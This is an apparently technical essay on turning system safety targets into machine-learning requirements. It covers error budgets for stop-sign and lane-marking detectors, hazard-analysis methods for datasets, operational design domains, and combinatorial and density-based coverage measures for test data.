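probability of no warning = the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. The result stays within 2 in 10,000 if p is at most about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to 0.1, which means a recall of at least 0.9. At p = 0.1, the formula gives about 1 lost warning in 20,000, a fourfold margin.

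A network that misses 1 image in 10 can satisfy such a strict objective only because the formula treats the 12 images as independent, but they show the same sign in the same light a fraction of a second apart. Suppose glare makes the network miss all 12 images of 1 sign in 50, and it misses about 8% of images of the other signs. It would still meet the limit of 0.1 per image but give no warning for at least 2% of signs, which is 100 times the objective.

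Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements as long as testers do not rely on it when checking them. This defence is only partial, because testers who check only the recall of 0.9, rather than whole sequences of images, would not notice the signs lost to glare. The objective applies to signs, so testers need to count how many signs the system misses, however many images they have of each.

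The permitted error rate also depends on the software's confirmation rule, and a small change to that rule can double the rate for the same safety objective. If the software required 7 detections instead of 6, the network could miss at most about 8.7% of images. If it required 5, the limit would be about 17.7%. The earlier assessment, which required 5 and used a different statistical approximation, arrived at 19%.

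### The lane-centring case study

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer derivation for a car that keeps itself in the centre of a US highway lane. The car must leave the safe part of the road less than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). The paper uses this rate to derive a limit for the perception system: its estimate of the car's sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 consecutive frames. The permitted probability of breaking that limit is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

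The probability that the lane-marking detection model fails in all of the 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that failures tend to persist, and represent this with a growth factor of 1.05. They calculate that the model may fail in at most 2.7% of frames, so its accuracy must be at least 0.973.

One can reproduce this figure by multiplying 143 failure probabilities together, starting at 0.027 and making each one 5% larger than the last. But in this reconstruction the "probabilities" exceed 1 after about 75 frames, and the last is about 27. If they stopped growing at 1, the permitted error rate would be about 24% instead of 2.7%. If one failure always led to another, the first could have a probability of at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. By contrast, making the target of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ ten times stricter would only lower the original answer from 2.70% to about 2.65%. The accuracy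 requirement therefore depends far more on how failures persist than on how safe the car has to be.

Shahbeigi and colleagues weigh the calculated accuracy of 0.973 against other safeguards in the car and against test results, and set the requirement at 0.889. This permits errors in 11.1% of frames, about four times the calculated rate of 2.7%, and they don't show how the safeguards compensate for the additional errors. They also require a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. If markings are visible in nearly every frame, a recall of 0.910 allows errors in about 9% of frames, which is compatible with an accuracy of 0.889 but not with 0.973.

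The paper leaves the full derivations to later work, so a better justification may follow. For now, an assessor can trace the figure of 0.889 to a system requirement but can't calculate it from 10⁻⁸.

### Dividing the error budget by harm

These calculations mostly treat errors of one kind as equally harmful, but such errors often differ in severity. In the example of the misread 40 mph sign, a car that reads the limit as 70 may have about three times the kinetic energy it should, while one that reads it as 30 only drives too slowly. A single error rate for 40 mph signs would allow as many of the dangerous mistakes as the milder ones, so a team needs a separate limit for each.

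The risk of an error also depends on the surroundings. Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that missing a speed-limit sign is less risky on an empty highway than on a busy one. Similarly, Shahbeigi and colleagues contrast overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement with overlooking one in the car's path.

Accident data can help set the severity weights. Gamerdinger and colleagues use a statistical model that estimates a pedestrian's risk of death from the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. Assuming its speeds are in km/h, the model gives a 40-year-old about a 0.7% chance of dying at 30 km/h and 4.8% at 50 km/h. If deaths were the only harm that counted, a miss that led to a collision at 50 km/h should get about 6.5 times the weight of one at 30 km/h. They also multiply the worst error in a scene by 16 and the next worst by 4, so that many good detections don't outweigh one dangerous miss. These multipliers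 are a matter of judgement, and the result is a score between 0 and 1, which engineers cannot compare directly with a tolerable number of deaths per mile.

For the illustrative detector, suppose a miss on a rainy night does five times as much harm as a miss in any other cell. The error budget is the expected harm per sign if the detector missed 1 sign in 500 and every miss had a weight of 1. The sum of exposure × miss rate × severity weight over all cells must therefore not exceed 1/500. Many sets of miss rates satisfy this condition, and the table gives three that use the whole budget.

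| Cell | Exposure | Severity weight | Limit if every cell has the same miss rate | Limit if every sign carries the same expected harm | Limit if every cell causes the same total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 1 | 1 in 560 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Clear night | 20% | 1 | 1 in 560 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 400 |
| Rainy day | 7% | 1 | 1 in 560 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 140 |
| Rainy night | 3% | 5 | 1 in 560 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 300 |

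If the miss rate is the same everywhere, a stop sign on a rainy night is five times as dangerous as any other. If the team instead allows each cell the same total harm, the limits depend on how it draws the cells. Splitting clear days into mornings and afternoons would change every limit, even though the roads stayed the same.

Equal expected harm per sign is the easiest division to defend, since nobody faces a more dangerous junction just because of the weather. But the rarest cell gets the strictest limit, so rainy nights will need far more test examples than they would get in proportion to their 3% share of encounters. If the detector cannot reach 1 in 2,500, the team could allow more misses on rainy nights and fewer elsewhere, but it would have to justify exposing some people to more risk than others. Alternatively, it could exclude rainy nights from the ODD.

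### False alarms set a second limit

A limit on misses alone is easy to meet, since a detector that reported a stop sign in every frame would never miss one. But the car would keep stopping for no reason, and other vehicles might hit it from behind or swerve to overtake. This is why Paterson and colleagues include the limit on false detections. Gauerhof and colleagues mention unnecessary stops but leave them out of their analysis. Pai also leaves out false detections and concedes that this makes the resulting requirements too optimistic.

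Engineers can derive the second limit the same way as the first. Suppose the illustrative car is allowed one false stop per 10,000 miles. At an average of 30 mph and 30 frames per second, it would process about 36 million frames over that distance. A false-detection rate of 1% per frame would produce 360,000 false detections, so the braking software has to wait for several detections instead of acting on a single frame. The 1% limit makes sense only together with that rule.

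In Pai's example, requiring 5 detections out of 12 instead of 7 roughly doubles the permitted miss rate per image, but it also makes false warnings more common. If the network made a false detection in 1 image in 10, and these errors were independent, the rate of false warnings would rise from about 1 in 20,000 sequences to about 1 in 230.

The confidence threshold involves the same trade-off. *Unsupervised spiking feature learning for event-based pedestrian crossing detection* (2026) reports results for a detector tested on synthetic data. It detected 71.6% of crossings at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 83.5% at 10%. When at least 90% of its alerts had to be correct, it detected only 42.2%. Bad weather reduced the share detected at any given false-alarm rate, so a threshold that satisfies both limits on a clear day may fail one of them in rain.

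If no threshold satisfies both limits, the team has to improve the detector, perhaps with more data from the conditions where it fails, or change the sensors, the surrounding software or the ODD. The team can use pictures of stop signs to measure how often the detector misses them. Checking the limit on false alarms also requires pictures of roads without stop signs, including trees and advertising boards that the detector might mistake for one, to measure how often it stops the car unnecessarily.

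## Deciding which data is relevant and which conditions it must contain

Once a team has limits on misses and false alarms, it must list the features that have to vary across the photographs in its dataset, such as rain or the distance to the sign. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, start the list by mapping each safety requirement and each aspect of the ODD to a requirement on the data. They then extend it by looking for ways the dataset could contribute to a hazard.

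### Four ways to search a dataset for hazards

Abbaspour and colleagues recommend four methods for this search, all of which engineers used long before they had to worry about training data.

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. Analysts describe what should happen, then apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to find ways it could go differently. "No" might lead them to notice that a dataset has no pedestrians at night. The method is good for finding missing conditions and wrong labels early, but it takes a lot of work and depends on what the analysts know.

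A fault tree starts from the hazard and works back to its causes, which analysts join with "and" or "or". In the illustrative car's tree, an "and" joins two causes, a sign missing from the map and the camera failing to detect it. Analysts can then identify unmapped signs as a group, which they would not find by listing kinds of weather. They can also attach probabilities to the branches, but they have to know the hazard before they can draw the tree.

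In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts work in the opposite direction. They take each part of the dataset, or each step in making it, and ask how it could fail and what the car would do as a result. If labellers overlook small, distant signs, the detector may learn to ignore them and the car will brake late. If neighbouring frames from one video end up in both the training and test data, the test results will look too good. Analysts can rank these failures and fix the worst first, but they may miss failures that do harm only in combination.

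Analysts using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treat accidents as failures of control. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and look for actions that would be unsafe. Suppose the illustrative car's map team stops recording temporary signs because the signs move too often, and doesn't tell the team collecting pictures. The car now relies on its camera for signs that the dataset lacks, although neither team has made an obvious mistake. STPA can uncover problems like this, but it takes expertise and produces more scenarios than most teams can easily prioritise.

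Abbaspour and colleagues suggest using all four methods together. They illustrate each one briefly but do not compare them on a real dataset, so it is unclear how many more gaps a team would find by adding a third or fourth method. A small team could probably get most of its feature list from a fault tree and guidewords, because the other two methods are more useful for finding mistakes in how people make the dataset.

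### Guidewords applied to a missed stop sign

The illustrative detector's intended behaviour is that the camera gets a clear view of each stop sign and the detector reports the sign in time for the car to stop. Applying three guidewords to that sentence gives the following table.

| Guideword | What could go differently | Feature the dataset must vary |
|---|---|---|
| No | No light reaches the sign except from the car's headlights | Lighting |
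| No | A parked lorry hides the whole sign | None, since no picture would show the sign |
| Less | Rain reduces the contrast between the sign and its background | Rain |
| Less | A branch leaves only part of the sign visible | Share of the sign hidden |
| Less | The sign takes up only a few pixels | Distance |
| Wrong | The sign stands in an unusual place, as at roadworks | Position and mounting |
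| Wrong | The sign faces traffic on another road | Direction the sign faces |
| Wrong | A labeller marks a stop sign as a different sign | None, since the remedy is to check the labels |

The table has six features, but the four cells used so far distinguish only lighting and rain. A dataset could fill all four and still contain no half-hidden signs. Including the other features creates many more combinations, and the team will have to decide which of them to count.

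The guidewords also fail to produce at least one important feature, the speed of the crossing traffic. Speed has little effect on how visible a sign is but a large effect on the harm caused by missing it. A team that asked only what makes signs hard to see would leave speed out, and could not then set a stricter limit for fast junctions. A team can look for features like this in the severity ratings from the hazard analysis.

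A candidate feature belongs on the list if it varies within the ODD and changes either the miss rate or the harm. If a trial detector misses signs on wooden and metal posts equally often, the team has some reason to drop post material. The team should be more cautious about dropping a feature that could matter in combination with another. A wet road, for example, may be harmless by day but cause glare at night.

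### Dataset creation as a process with hazards

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey of STPA studies of systems with learned components, found that most considered only what happens after deployment. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon looked at an earlier stage and treated the making of a dataset as a process with its own hazards.

One of Rismani and colleagues' cases is a model under development in the Netherlands to warn doctors of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. They list five hazards for the data stage: the dataset could break privacy rules, be unbalanced across the relevant labels, contain wrong labels, be too small, or include features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The last hazard is easy to overlook. If doctors order a certain test when they suspect sepsis, a model can score well by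 relying on the presence of that test, but it will be of little use for warning doctors who don't yet suspect it.

They link the unbalanced dataset to loss of the baby's life or health, loss of time, damage to the hospital's reputation and loss of quality. Next, they identify three groups of people who control the data: the collection team, the hospital's database manager and the processing team. They find nine unsafe actions, such as choosing the wrong patients or balancing the dataset improperly, and four scenarios that could explain them. In one, the team has not asked doctors what data it needs. In another, nobody has properly inspected the data or its summary statistics.

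These scenarios suggest practical safeguards, such as having doctors approve the feature list. An outside check would be especially valuable because the same people collected and processed the data. But the analysis does not specify how much imbalance is too much, and one of its explanations for improper balancing is "poor data balancing", which only restates the problem. The links to harm are also debatable. Rismani and colleagues do not connect a dataset that is too small with loss of life, although a model trained on too few cases of sepsis could easily miss one.

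### Edge cases, corner cases and missing parameters

Each listed feature needs a range, and the ends of the ranges deserve special attention. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) sort the data that an aircraft system could encounter by where it lies relative to those ranges. Their example is a model used during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from sea level to 15,000 feet.

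- **Nominal** data lies inside the ranges.
- An **edge case** has one parameter at its limit, such as Mach 0.1 at sea level.
- A **corner case** has several at their limits, such as Mach 0.4 at sea level. Some corners are infeasible: no aircraft stands still on a runway at 15,000 feet, because no airport is that high.
- An **outlier** lies outside the ranges. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so engineers must either widen the range or exclude those aircraft.
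- An **inlier** is there by mistake, as when a scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000.
- A **novelty** lies within every listed range but should not count as part of the ODD, because the engineers left out a parameter that matters.

Kaakai and colleagues require the model to behave correctly on edge cases and feasible corner cases. Ordinary operation produces few of either, so a team has to look for them. For the stop-sign detector, one corner case would combine the heaviest rain and the darkest road the ODD allows. A case can be at a limit without being dangerous. The brightest daylight the ODD allows is also an edge case, for example, but it may be the easiest condition of all.

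The take-off example also includes a novelty. Its ODD lists speed and altitude but not air temperature, and in warmer air the same speed and altitude can call for a different response. The model receives values that look normal and gives the wrong answer. A monitor on the aircraft may not catch this, because engineers who knew to monitor temperature would already have included it in the ODD. According to Kaakai and colleagues, engineers find such gaps through testing, ODD reviews or experience in service, and fix them by adding the missing parameter.

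### Operating conditions drawn from recorded data

Experts may also get the ranges wrong, or not know how the parameters depend on one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose building the ODD from recorded conditions instead. Their method gives any new condition a closeness to each recorded one, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It combines these into a single score:

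score = 1 − the product, over all recorded conditions, of (1 − closeness)

A condition with a closeness of 0.5 to each of two records, and 0 to the rest, would score 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Conditions that score above a threshold count as inside the ODD. Engineers use held-back records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar records. If they also have examples of conditions known to be outside the ODD, the method reduces the influence of nearby records until those examples score low.

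Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODDs they knew. More than 99% of the test conditions it accepted were inside the true ODD. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of conditions like those recorded, it accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for one part and 46% for the other, because the recordings did not cover large areas of the ODD. In a separate test on a region they had deliberately cut out, it wrongly accepted 4.2% of conditions, compared with 54.7% for the simpler method of drawing the tightest convex boundary around the data.

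This makes the method useful for finding combinations that experts have overlooked, but unreliable for judging completeness. If a team derives the ODD from its own dataset, the dataset will look nearly complete whatever it lacks. A stop-sign team that never drove on rainy nights would get an ODD without rainy nights. The team would do better to derive the ODD from a separate source, such as records of a year of ordinary driving, and compare the result with the experts' list. Christensen and colleagues present the method as a supplement to expert knowledge and warn that it shows where data is dense rather than which conditions are safe.

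### A test for relevance

Data can cover every condition on the list and still come from an unsuitable source. Hawkins and colleagues suggest writing relevance requirements that specify acceptable sources. For a model that reads X-rays in British hospitals, they would accept only images representative of the machines used there, since other machines may process images differently and leave different marks on them. The rule is clear, but it could exclude thousands of useful images without anyone checking whether those marks affect the diagnosis.

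A team can turn relevance into something testable by tying it to the error budget. It admits a source of training data only if using it does not worsen the safety-related error by more than a set part of the budget. For the stop-sign detector, with illustrative figures, the test would work as follows:

1. The budget is 1 miss in 500 signs, and the team lets each new source use up at most a tenth of it, or 1 extra miss in 5,000.
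2. The team trains one detector without the new source and another with it, keeping everything else the same.
3. It runs both on real pictures from the car's own camera, taken within the ODD and kept apart from the final verification data.
4. It admits the source if it can rule out an increase of more than 1 in 5,000, and if the total miss rate stays within the budget.

The allowance has to cover all the sources together, because five sources that each used a tenth of the budget would use half of it. The team should also check each cell separately, because simulator images might reduce misses on rainy nights but increase them on clear days.

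For the X-ray model, the hospital would add the foreign machine's images to the training data and count missed tumours on images from its own machines. The model might miss fewer tumours if the extra images included kinds that the hospital seldom sees. But if most of the foreign images came from cancer patients, it might miss more, because it could learn to treat that machine's marks as a sign of cancer and rely less on the tumours themselves.

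Similar doubts arise about a camera on a different vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of video from an experimental version of a car, where the team assumes that differences in how the car moves will not affect the pictures. The test would measure any effect. Hawkins and colleagues also ask teams that use simulators to identify the gaps between the simulation and reality and show that these do not matter for safety. Testing on real pictures is a direct way to do so, but teams often use simulators because real pictures are scarce. A team with no real pictures of rainy nights cannot run the test for those conditions.

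The test also requires many signs. If the two detectors disagree about 1 sign in 1,000 and miss equally many overall, the team would still need about 68,000 test signs to rule out, with 95% confidence, an increase in the miss rate of more than 1 in 5,000. A team with fewer signs could compare the detectors on a more common error, such as misses in single frames, but it would have to show that this error rises and falls with the number of missed signs.

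Test data needs a different check, because a source that is too easy would make the detector look safer than it is. The team could photograph the same signs with both cameras and compare the detector's miss rates.

### The kidney-injury dataset

DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney injury shows how much can depend on one feature, in this case the patient's sex. DeepMind trained it on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and it predicted 55.8% of cases in hospital up to 48 hours ahead, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*. Although 93.6% of the patients were men, about 45,000 were women, so the dataset would easily have met a minimum of 1,000 patients of each sex.

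Hawkins and colleagues argue that the developers should have set an explicit requirement for balance between the sexes. Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* reports that the original study disclosed the small share of women and acknowledged the potential problem. But unlike a requirement, a disclosure does not oblige anyone to collect more data or restrict the model's use.

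Later researchers found that balancing the data only partly solved the problem. *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, from the University of Michigan, describes how Jie Cao and colleagues rebuilt aspects of the model and tested it on 278,813 VA hospital stays and 165,359 at the university's hospitals. It performed worse for women in both. They then extended it with data from the university's patients, who were more evenly split between the sexes. This improved overall performance and narrowed the gap between men and women at the university, but widened the gap at the VA.

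A data source can therefore be relevant to one hospital but not to another, even when both have the same gap to close. Cao's team also compared similar women from the two hospital systems, and the model still performed differently. They concluded that neither the patients' characteristics nor the small number of women explained the remaining gap, and that the likely cause was how differently the VA treats men and women. If they are right, the unlisted feature was medical practice rather than sex, and counting women would not have revealed it.

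### Finding a feature that nobody listed

An omission of this kind usually shows up as clustered errors. Suppose the illustrative detector misses 40 of 20,000 test signs (1 in 500), and a reviewer notices that 12 of the 40 have flashing lights around the edge. The reviewer then checks a random sample of all the test signs and finds that only 2% have such lights, which implies about 400 in the full set. The detector is therefore missing about 1 in 33 signs with flashing lights and 1 in 700 of the others. It meets its overall limit, but the car would be dangerous in a town that fitted flashing lights to all its stop signs.

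*An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* examined models for intensive-care patients by sex, age and diagnosis. Kidney injury is more common in some of these groups than in others, which changes some of the usual scores, so the researchers corrected for it. They then found no problem in transferring the models between men and women, but they did find one with patients aged 16 to 30, which a check by sex alone would have missed. Reviewers who try a hundred features will also find a few clusters by chance, so they should confirm any cluster on new data before acting on it.

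Once the team has confirmed a cluster, it can add the feature to the list, label the existing pictures for it and collect more where there are too few. More data may not be enough. If the camera cannot properly capture how the lights flash, the team needs a different camera and should exclude such signs from the ODD until it has one. At the VA, more records of women would reflect the same differences in treatment, so the developers might have to change the model's inputs or set separate alarm thresholds.

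Reviewers can see errors cluster on a feature only if the test data contains that feature. If the same people write one list for both the development and the verification data, a feature they forget may be missing from both, in which case the errors it causes will first appear on the road. Having the verification team write its own list before seeing the developers' list takes little effort and helps guard against this. It also helps to record more about each example than the current list requires, such as the place, the temperature and the camera settings, because reviewers cannot check later whether errors cluster on something that nobody recorded.

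## Measuring coverage and deciding how much is enough

Once a team has listed the features that matter and their ranges, it can count how many of the resulting cells its dataset contains. The same 25 pictures can score 100% or 1.4%, depending on which combinations the team counts.

### Counting combinations of conditions

Paterson and colleagues list six features for their road-sign detector. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each. Rain and fog range from none to high, and glare is either absent or comes from an angle of 0, 30 or 60 degrees. Ambient light (normal, bright or dark), the hidden part of the sign (none, 10% or 50%) and damage (absent, minor or severe) have three levels each. Taking one level of each feature gives the 1,728 full combinations mentioned earlier (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3).

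Software testers often count smaller combinations instead. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define coverage for combinations of t features at a time:

t-way coverage = number of different t-way combinations in the dataset ÷ number of valid t-way combinations

Heavy rain with severe damage is a two-way combination, or pair. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, so pairing them with each other gives 3 × 16 = 48 pairs. Pairing a four-level feature with a three-level one adds 9 × 12 = 108, and pairing the three-level features with each other adds 3 × 9 = 27, for a total of 183. The same method gives 64 + 432 + 324 + 27 = 847 triples.

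Each picture contains 15 pairs, so a few pictures can cover many pairs. Testers use covering arrays, which are lists of tests that include every combination of a given size. One such array covers all 183 pairs in 25 pictures. The table compares this 25-picture dataset with a much larger one, which has every full combination except those with both heavy rain and dense fog.

| Combinations counted | Number required | Coverage of the 25 pictures | Coverage of the larger dataset |
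|---|---|---|---|
| Single levels | 21 | 100% | 100% |
| Pairs | 183 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Triples | 847 | At most 59% | 98.5% |
| Sets of four | 2,196 | At most 17% | 97.1% |
| All six features | 1,728 | At most 1.4% | 93.8% |

Anyone who looked only at pairs would prefer the 25 pictures.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* also uses a stricter measure, the share of feature pairs for which every combination is present. The larger dataset scores 14 out of 15 on this measure, or 93%, because rain and fog are the only pair with a combination missing. The paper applies the measure to 7,489 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables, most of which had only two values. In those tests, 18% of the pairs of variables lacked at least one combination.

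Counting single levels is the weakest check. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a search that tried 631 points, about 55% of a grid of test conditions. The search included every level of every feature, so its coverage index was 1, the maximum, but it missed two small regions where the controller sometimes worked. A search could miss small dangerous regions in the same way.

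Paterson and colleagues report only one shortage, of images with heavy rain, and counting the images at each level of a feature would have revealed it. They record the levels of all the features for each image, so they could also have counted the missing combinations of levels.

### Why pairs may not be enough

*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that most software failures are triggered by one or two conditions, and nearly all by a combination of at most six. It recommends testing all combinations of four to six conditions, because testing only pairs would miss many failures. With only six features, however, testing every six-way combination means testing all 1,728 combinations of their values.

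NIST's *Autonomous Systems* attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. A dataset could contain all six pairs of these factors but no picture with all four.

NIST's rule comes from conventional software and may not hold for learned models. Cody and colleagues note that a learned model's faults are not always reproducible, so testing each combination once may not be enough. They also tested whether coverage is related to errors, which critics had denied. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on images rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and where an autoencoder places it. An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses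 images into a few numbers, so that similar images end up close together.

The network did worse on images with at least one pair of values missing from its training data. At 30 degrees, it correctly identified 76% of the images whose pairs were all covered and 51% of the others. At 90 degrees, the figures were 21% and 9%. Coverage therefore helped to find difficult images, but fully covered images were not safe either, since the network misread most of them at 90 degrees.

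Cody and colleagues' overall correlation is weaker evidence for a safety case because it relates accuracy to the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images. That share rose steadily with the angle. A safety assessor would want to know what share of the pairs in the rotated images was missing from the training data. This second share was 7% at 15, 60 and 75 degrees, but accuracy at those angles was 95%, 27% and 20%. All three rotations would have met a limit such as "at most 7% of pairs missing".

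The correlation also depended on the choice of features. It disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder's feature, because the loop and ink features hardly change as a digit rotates. A stop-sign team could likewise reach 100% coverage and learn very little about its detector if it counted combinations of features that don't affect the detector.

### Coverage of an aircraft collision-avoidance system

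Counting every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to reduce the number without discarding dangerous cases. Their method, developed at the German Aerospace Center, is a response to EASA's demand for test data that covers the whole ODD. It has five steps:

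1. **Grouping.** Engineers merge related features, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, after checking that this does not hide a distinction that matters for safety.
2. **Dependencies.** They work out which features depend on one another, and whether the relationship follows from physics or has to be estimated from data.
3. **Constraints.** They use those relationships to remove combinations that are impossible or cannot lead to harm.
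4. **Bins.** They divide each remaining range into intervals, with narrower intervals where a small change has a larger effect on safety.
5. **Coverage test.** They list every combination of intervals that the data lacks, create new scenarios to fill the gaps and repeat the test until coverage reaches 100%.

Stefani and colleagues applied the method to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. The system has five inputs. They divided relative altitude into 100 intervals, the vertical speeds of the aircraft and the intruder into 32 each, and the time until the two are closest into 60. The fifth input, the previous advisory, has 9 possible values. This gives 55,296,000 combinations.

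They then reduced the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advisory to a single interval each, leaving 192,000 combinations. The intruder flew level in all their scenarios, and they argued that the previous advisory does not describe the encounter's geometry. This removed 99.7% of the combinations, far more than any later step, but it also meant that even 100% coverage of the rest would show nothing about a climbing intruder.

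The next reduction rests on physics. A near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to come within 100 feet of each other vertically, and the system's own aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute. If the intruder stays level, then:

largest relevant altitude difference = the smaller of 1,500 feet and (100 feet + 3,200 feet per minute × time left)

With 10 seconds left, an intruder more than about 633 feet above or below is too far away to matter. With 26 seconds or more, the whole range of 1,500 feet is relevant. If both aircraft could manoeuvre, the closing speed could double, and the whole range would be relevant with about 13 seconds or more left.

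A further constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. The two constraints together had the following effect:

| | Before the constraints | After the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Required combinations | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Combinations in the data | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |
| Combinations still missing | 185,545 | 74,415 |

Coverage fell because the constraints removed 69% of the combinations in the data but only 60% of those required. The lower coverage figure is more useful, since the constraints leave far fewer scenarios to create. Coverage was low despite the dataset's 1.97 million rows, many of which described similar encounters. Earlier experiments had produced the data for other purposes.

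Stefani and colleagues describe the reduction as conservative, meaning that it discards no combination relevant to safety. This is convincing for the altitude limit, which allows for the fastest possible approach, but less so for aircraft that are moving apart, because they may not keep doing so. An aircraft 200 feet below the intruder and descending, with 40 seconds left, has enough time to climb into the intruder's path. A faulty system might advise it to climb, and testing without such encounters could not reveal the fault.

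The case study also leaves two of the five steps largely untested. VerticalCAS has too few inputs to need grouping, and Stefani and colleagues divided each input's range into intervals of equal width, assuming that all parts of the range were equally critical. They present the study as a proof of concept and plan to try the method on a larger ODD.

### One example per cell

In this method, a combination counts as covered once one data point falls in it, even if the system gives the wrong advice there. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this and describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety. They suggest then deliberately introducing faults to test whether the scenarios in each combination would reveal them.

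Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one. They choose a desired number of examples, n, and calculate:

coverage of a scene type = the smaller of n and the number of examples, divided by n

With n = 100, a scene type with 40 examples has a coverage of 0.4. The researchers then reduce the score for complex scenes, assuming that these take more training to learn, and call the result competence. To test it, they trained a model to plan a car's path on data from Singapore and compared its errors in Boston with the competence scores. Higher scores went with slightly smaller errors, but the correlations were only about −0.1, so competence accounted for about 1% of the variation in the errors.

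Braat and colleagues suggest that their list of scenes left out features that affect performance, and that a model can do well in an unfamiliar scene by luck or by generalising. Their choice of n may also have contributed, because they set it to the average number of examples per scene type, which is unrelated to how many examples the planner needs.

The number of examples can also be misleading. The Singapore data contains 287 scenes of the car on a roundabout, but the scenes are half a second apart, so together they cover less than two and a half minutes of driving.

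### Inputs and the model's internal representation

Another objection to counting input conditions is that a neural network may not group them as engineers do. It may represent two scenes from different cells almost identically and two from the same cell very differently. A dataset that fills every cell could therefore leave large gaps in coverage of the network's internal representation.

Stefani and colleagues reply that the two kinds of coverage complement each other. Theirs addresses the conditions in which the system will operate, which are what a regulator asks about, and they hope to extend it to the internal representation. NIST is more sceptical of measuring coverage inside the network. Some researchers count how many artificial neurons the tests activate, but NIST considers it far from clear that this is related to safety and suggests that input coverage may be the only practical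 option.

Engineers also need to know what data to collect when they find a gap. If their dataset lacks half-hidden signs on rainy nights, they can photograph some, but they may not know what to photograph if the gap is among a network's internal values. Cody and colleagues' autoencoder offers a compromise because it groups images by appearance without access to the model under test, but its regions have no names to guide data collection.

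### Convex hulls, hyperspheres and densities

Some methods avoid intervals and measure how much of the space of possible conditions the data occupies. Stefani and colleagues summarise three that Hirschle and others examined. Suppose stop signs can appear at distances from 0 to 100 metres and a dataset has only two pictures, at 10 and 90 metres.

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. Here it runs from 10 to 90 metres, so coverage is 80%, even though there are no pictures between those two distances. Adding a thousand pictures at 50 metres would not change that percentage. Christensen and colleagues' test, described earlier, exposed the same weakness. The hull also becomes hard to calculate when there are many features.

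Hyperspheres are regions of a fixed radius around each example. With a radius of 5 metres, the two pictures cover 20 metres, or 20% of the range. With a radius of 50 metres, each covers 100 metres, and adding them gives an absurd 200%. The result depends almost entirely on the radius, which someone has to justify.

Kernel density estimation replaces each example with a smooth bump and adds the bumps together. The total would be high near 10 and 90 metres and close to zero at 50, which correctly identifies the gap. Hirschle's group proposed it as the method best suited to many features. Someone still has to choose how wide to make the bumps, and a low density shows only that examples are scarce, which may be harmless if the conditions they represent are equally rare in reality.

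Density estimation is the most useful of the three for deciding where to collect more data. Counting cells is easier to defend in a safety case, because an assessor can read the list of missing combinations and ask about each one.

### Completeness and representativeness

A dataset is representative if its conditions occur in the same proportions as in real use. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure this separately from completeness. The chi-squared test, a standard way to compare observed and expected counts, failed on their very large datasets because it treated even trivial differences as significant. They replaced it with two measures that do not grow with the number of rows. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

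KL divergence = the sum, over all intervals, of target share × ln(target share ÷ share in the dataset)

The first measure is zero for a perfect match, and they rate 0.5 or more as a failure. The second is Cramér's V, which divides the chi-squared result by the number of data points and takes the square root. They rate 0.4 or more as a failure.

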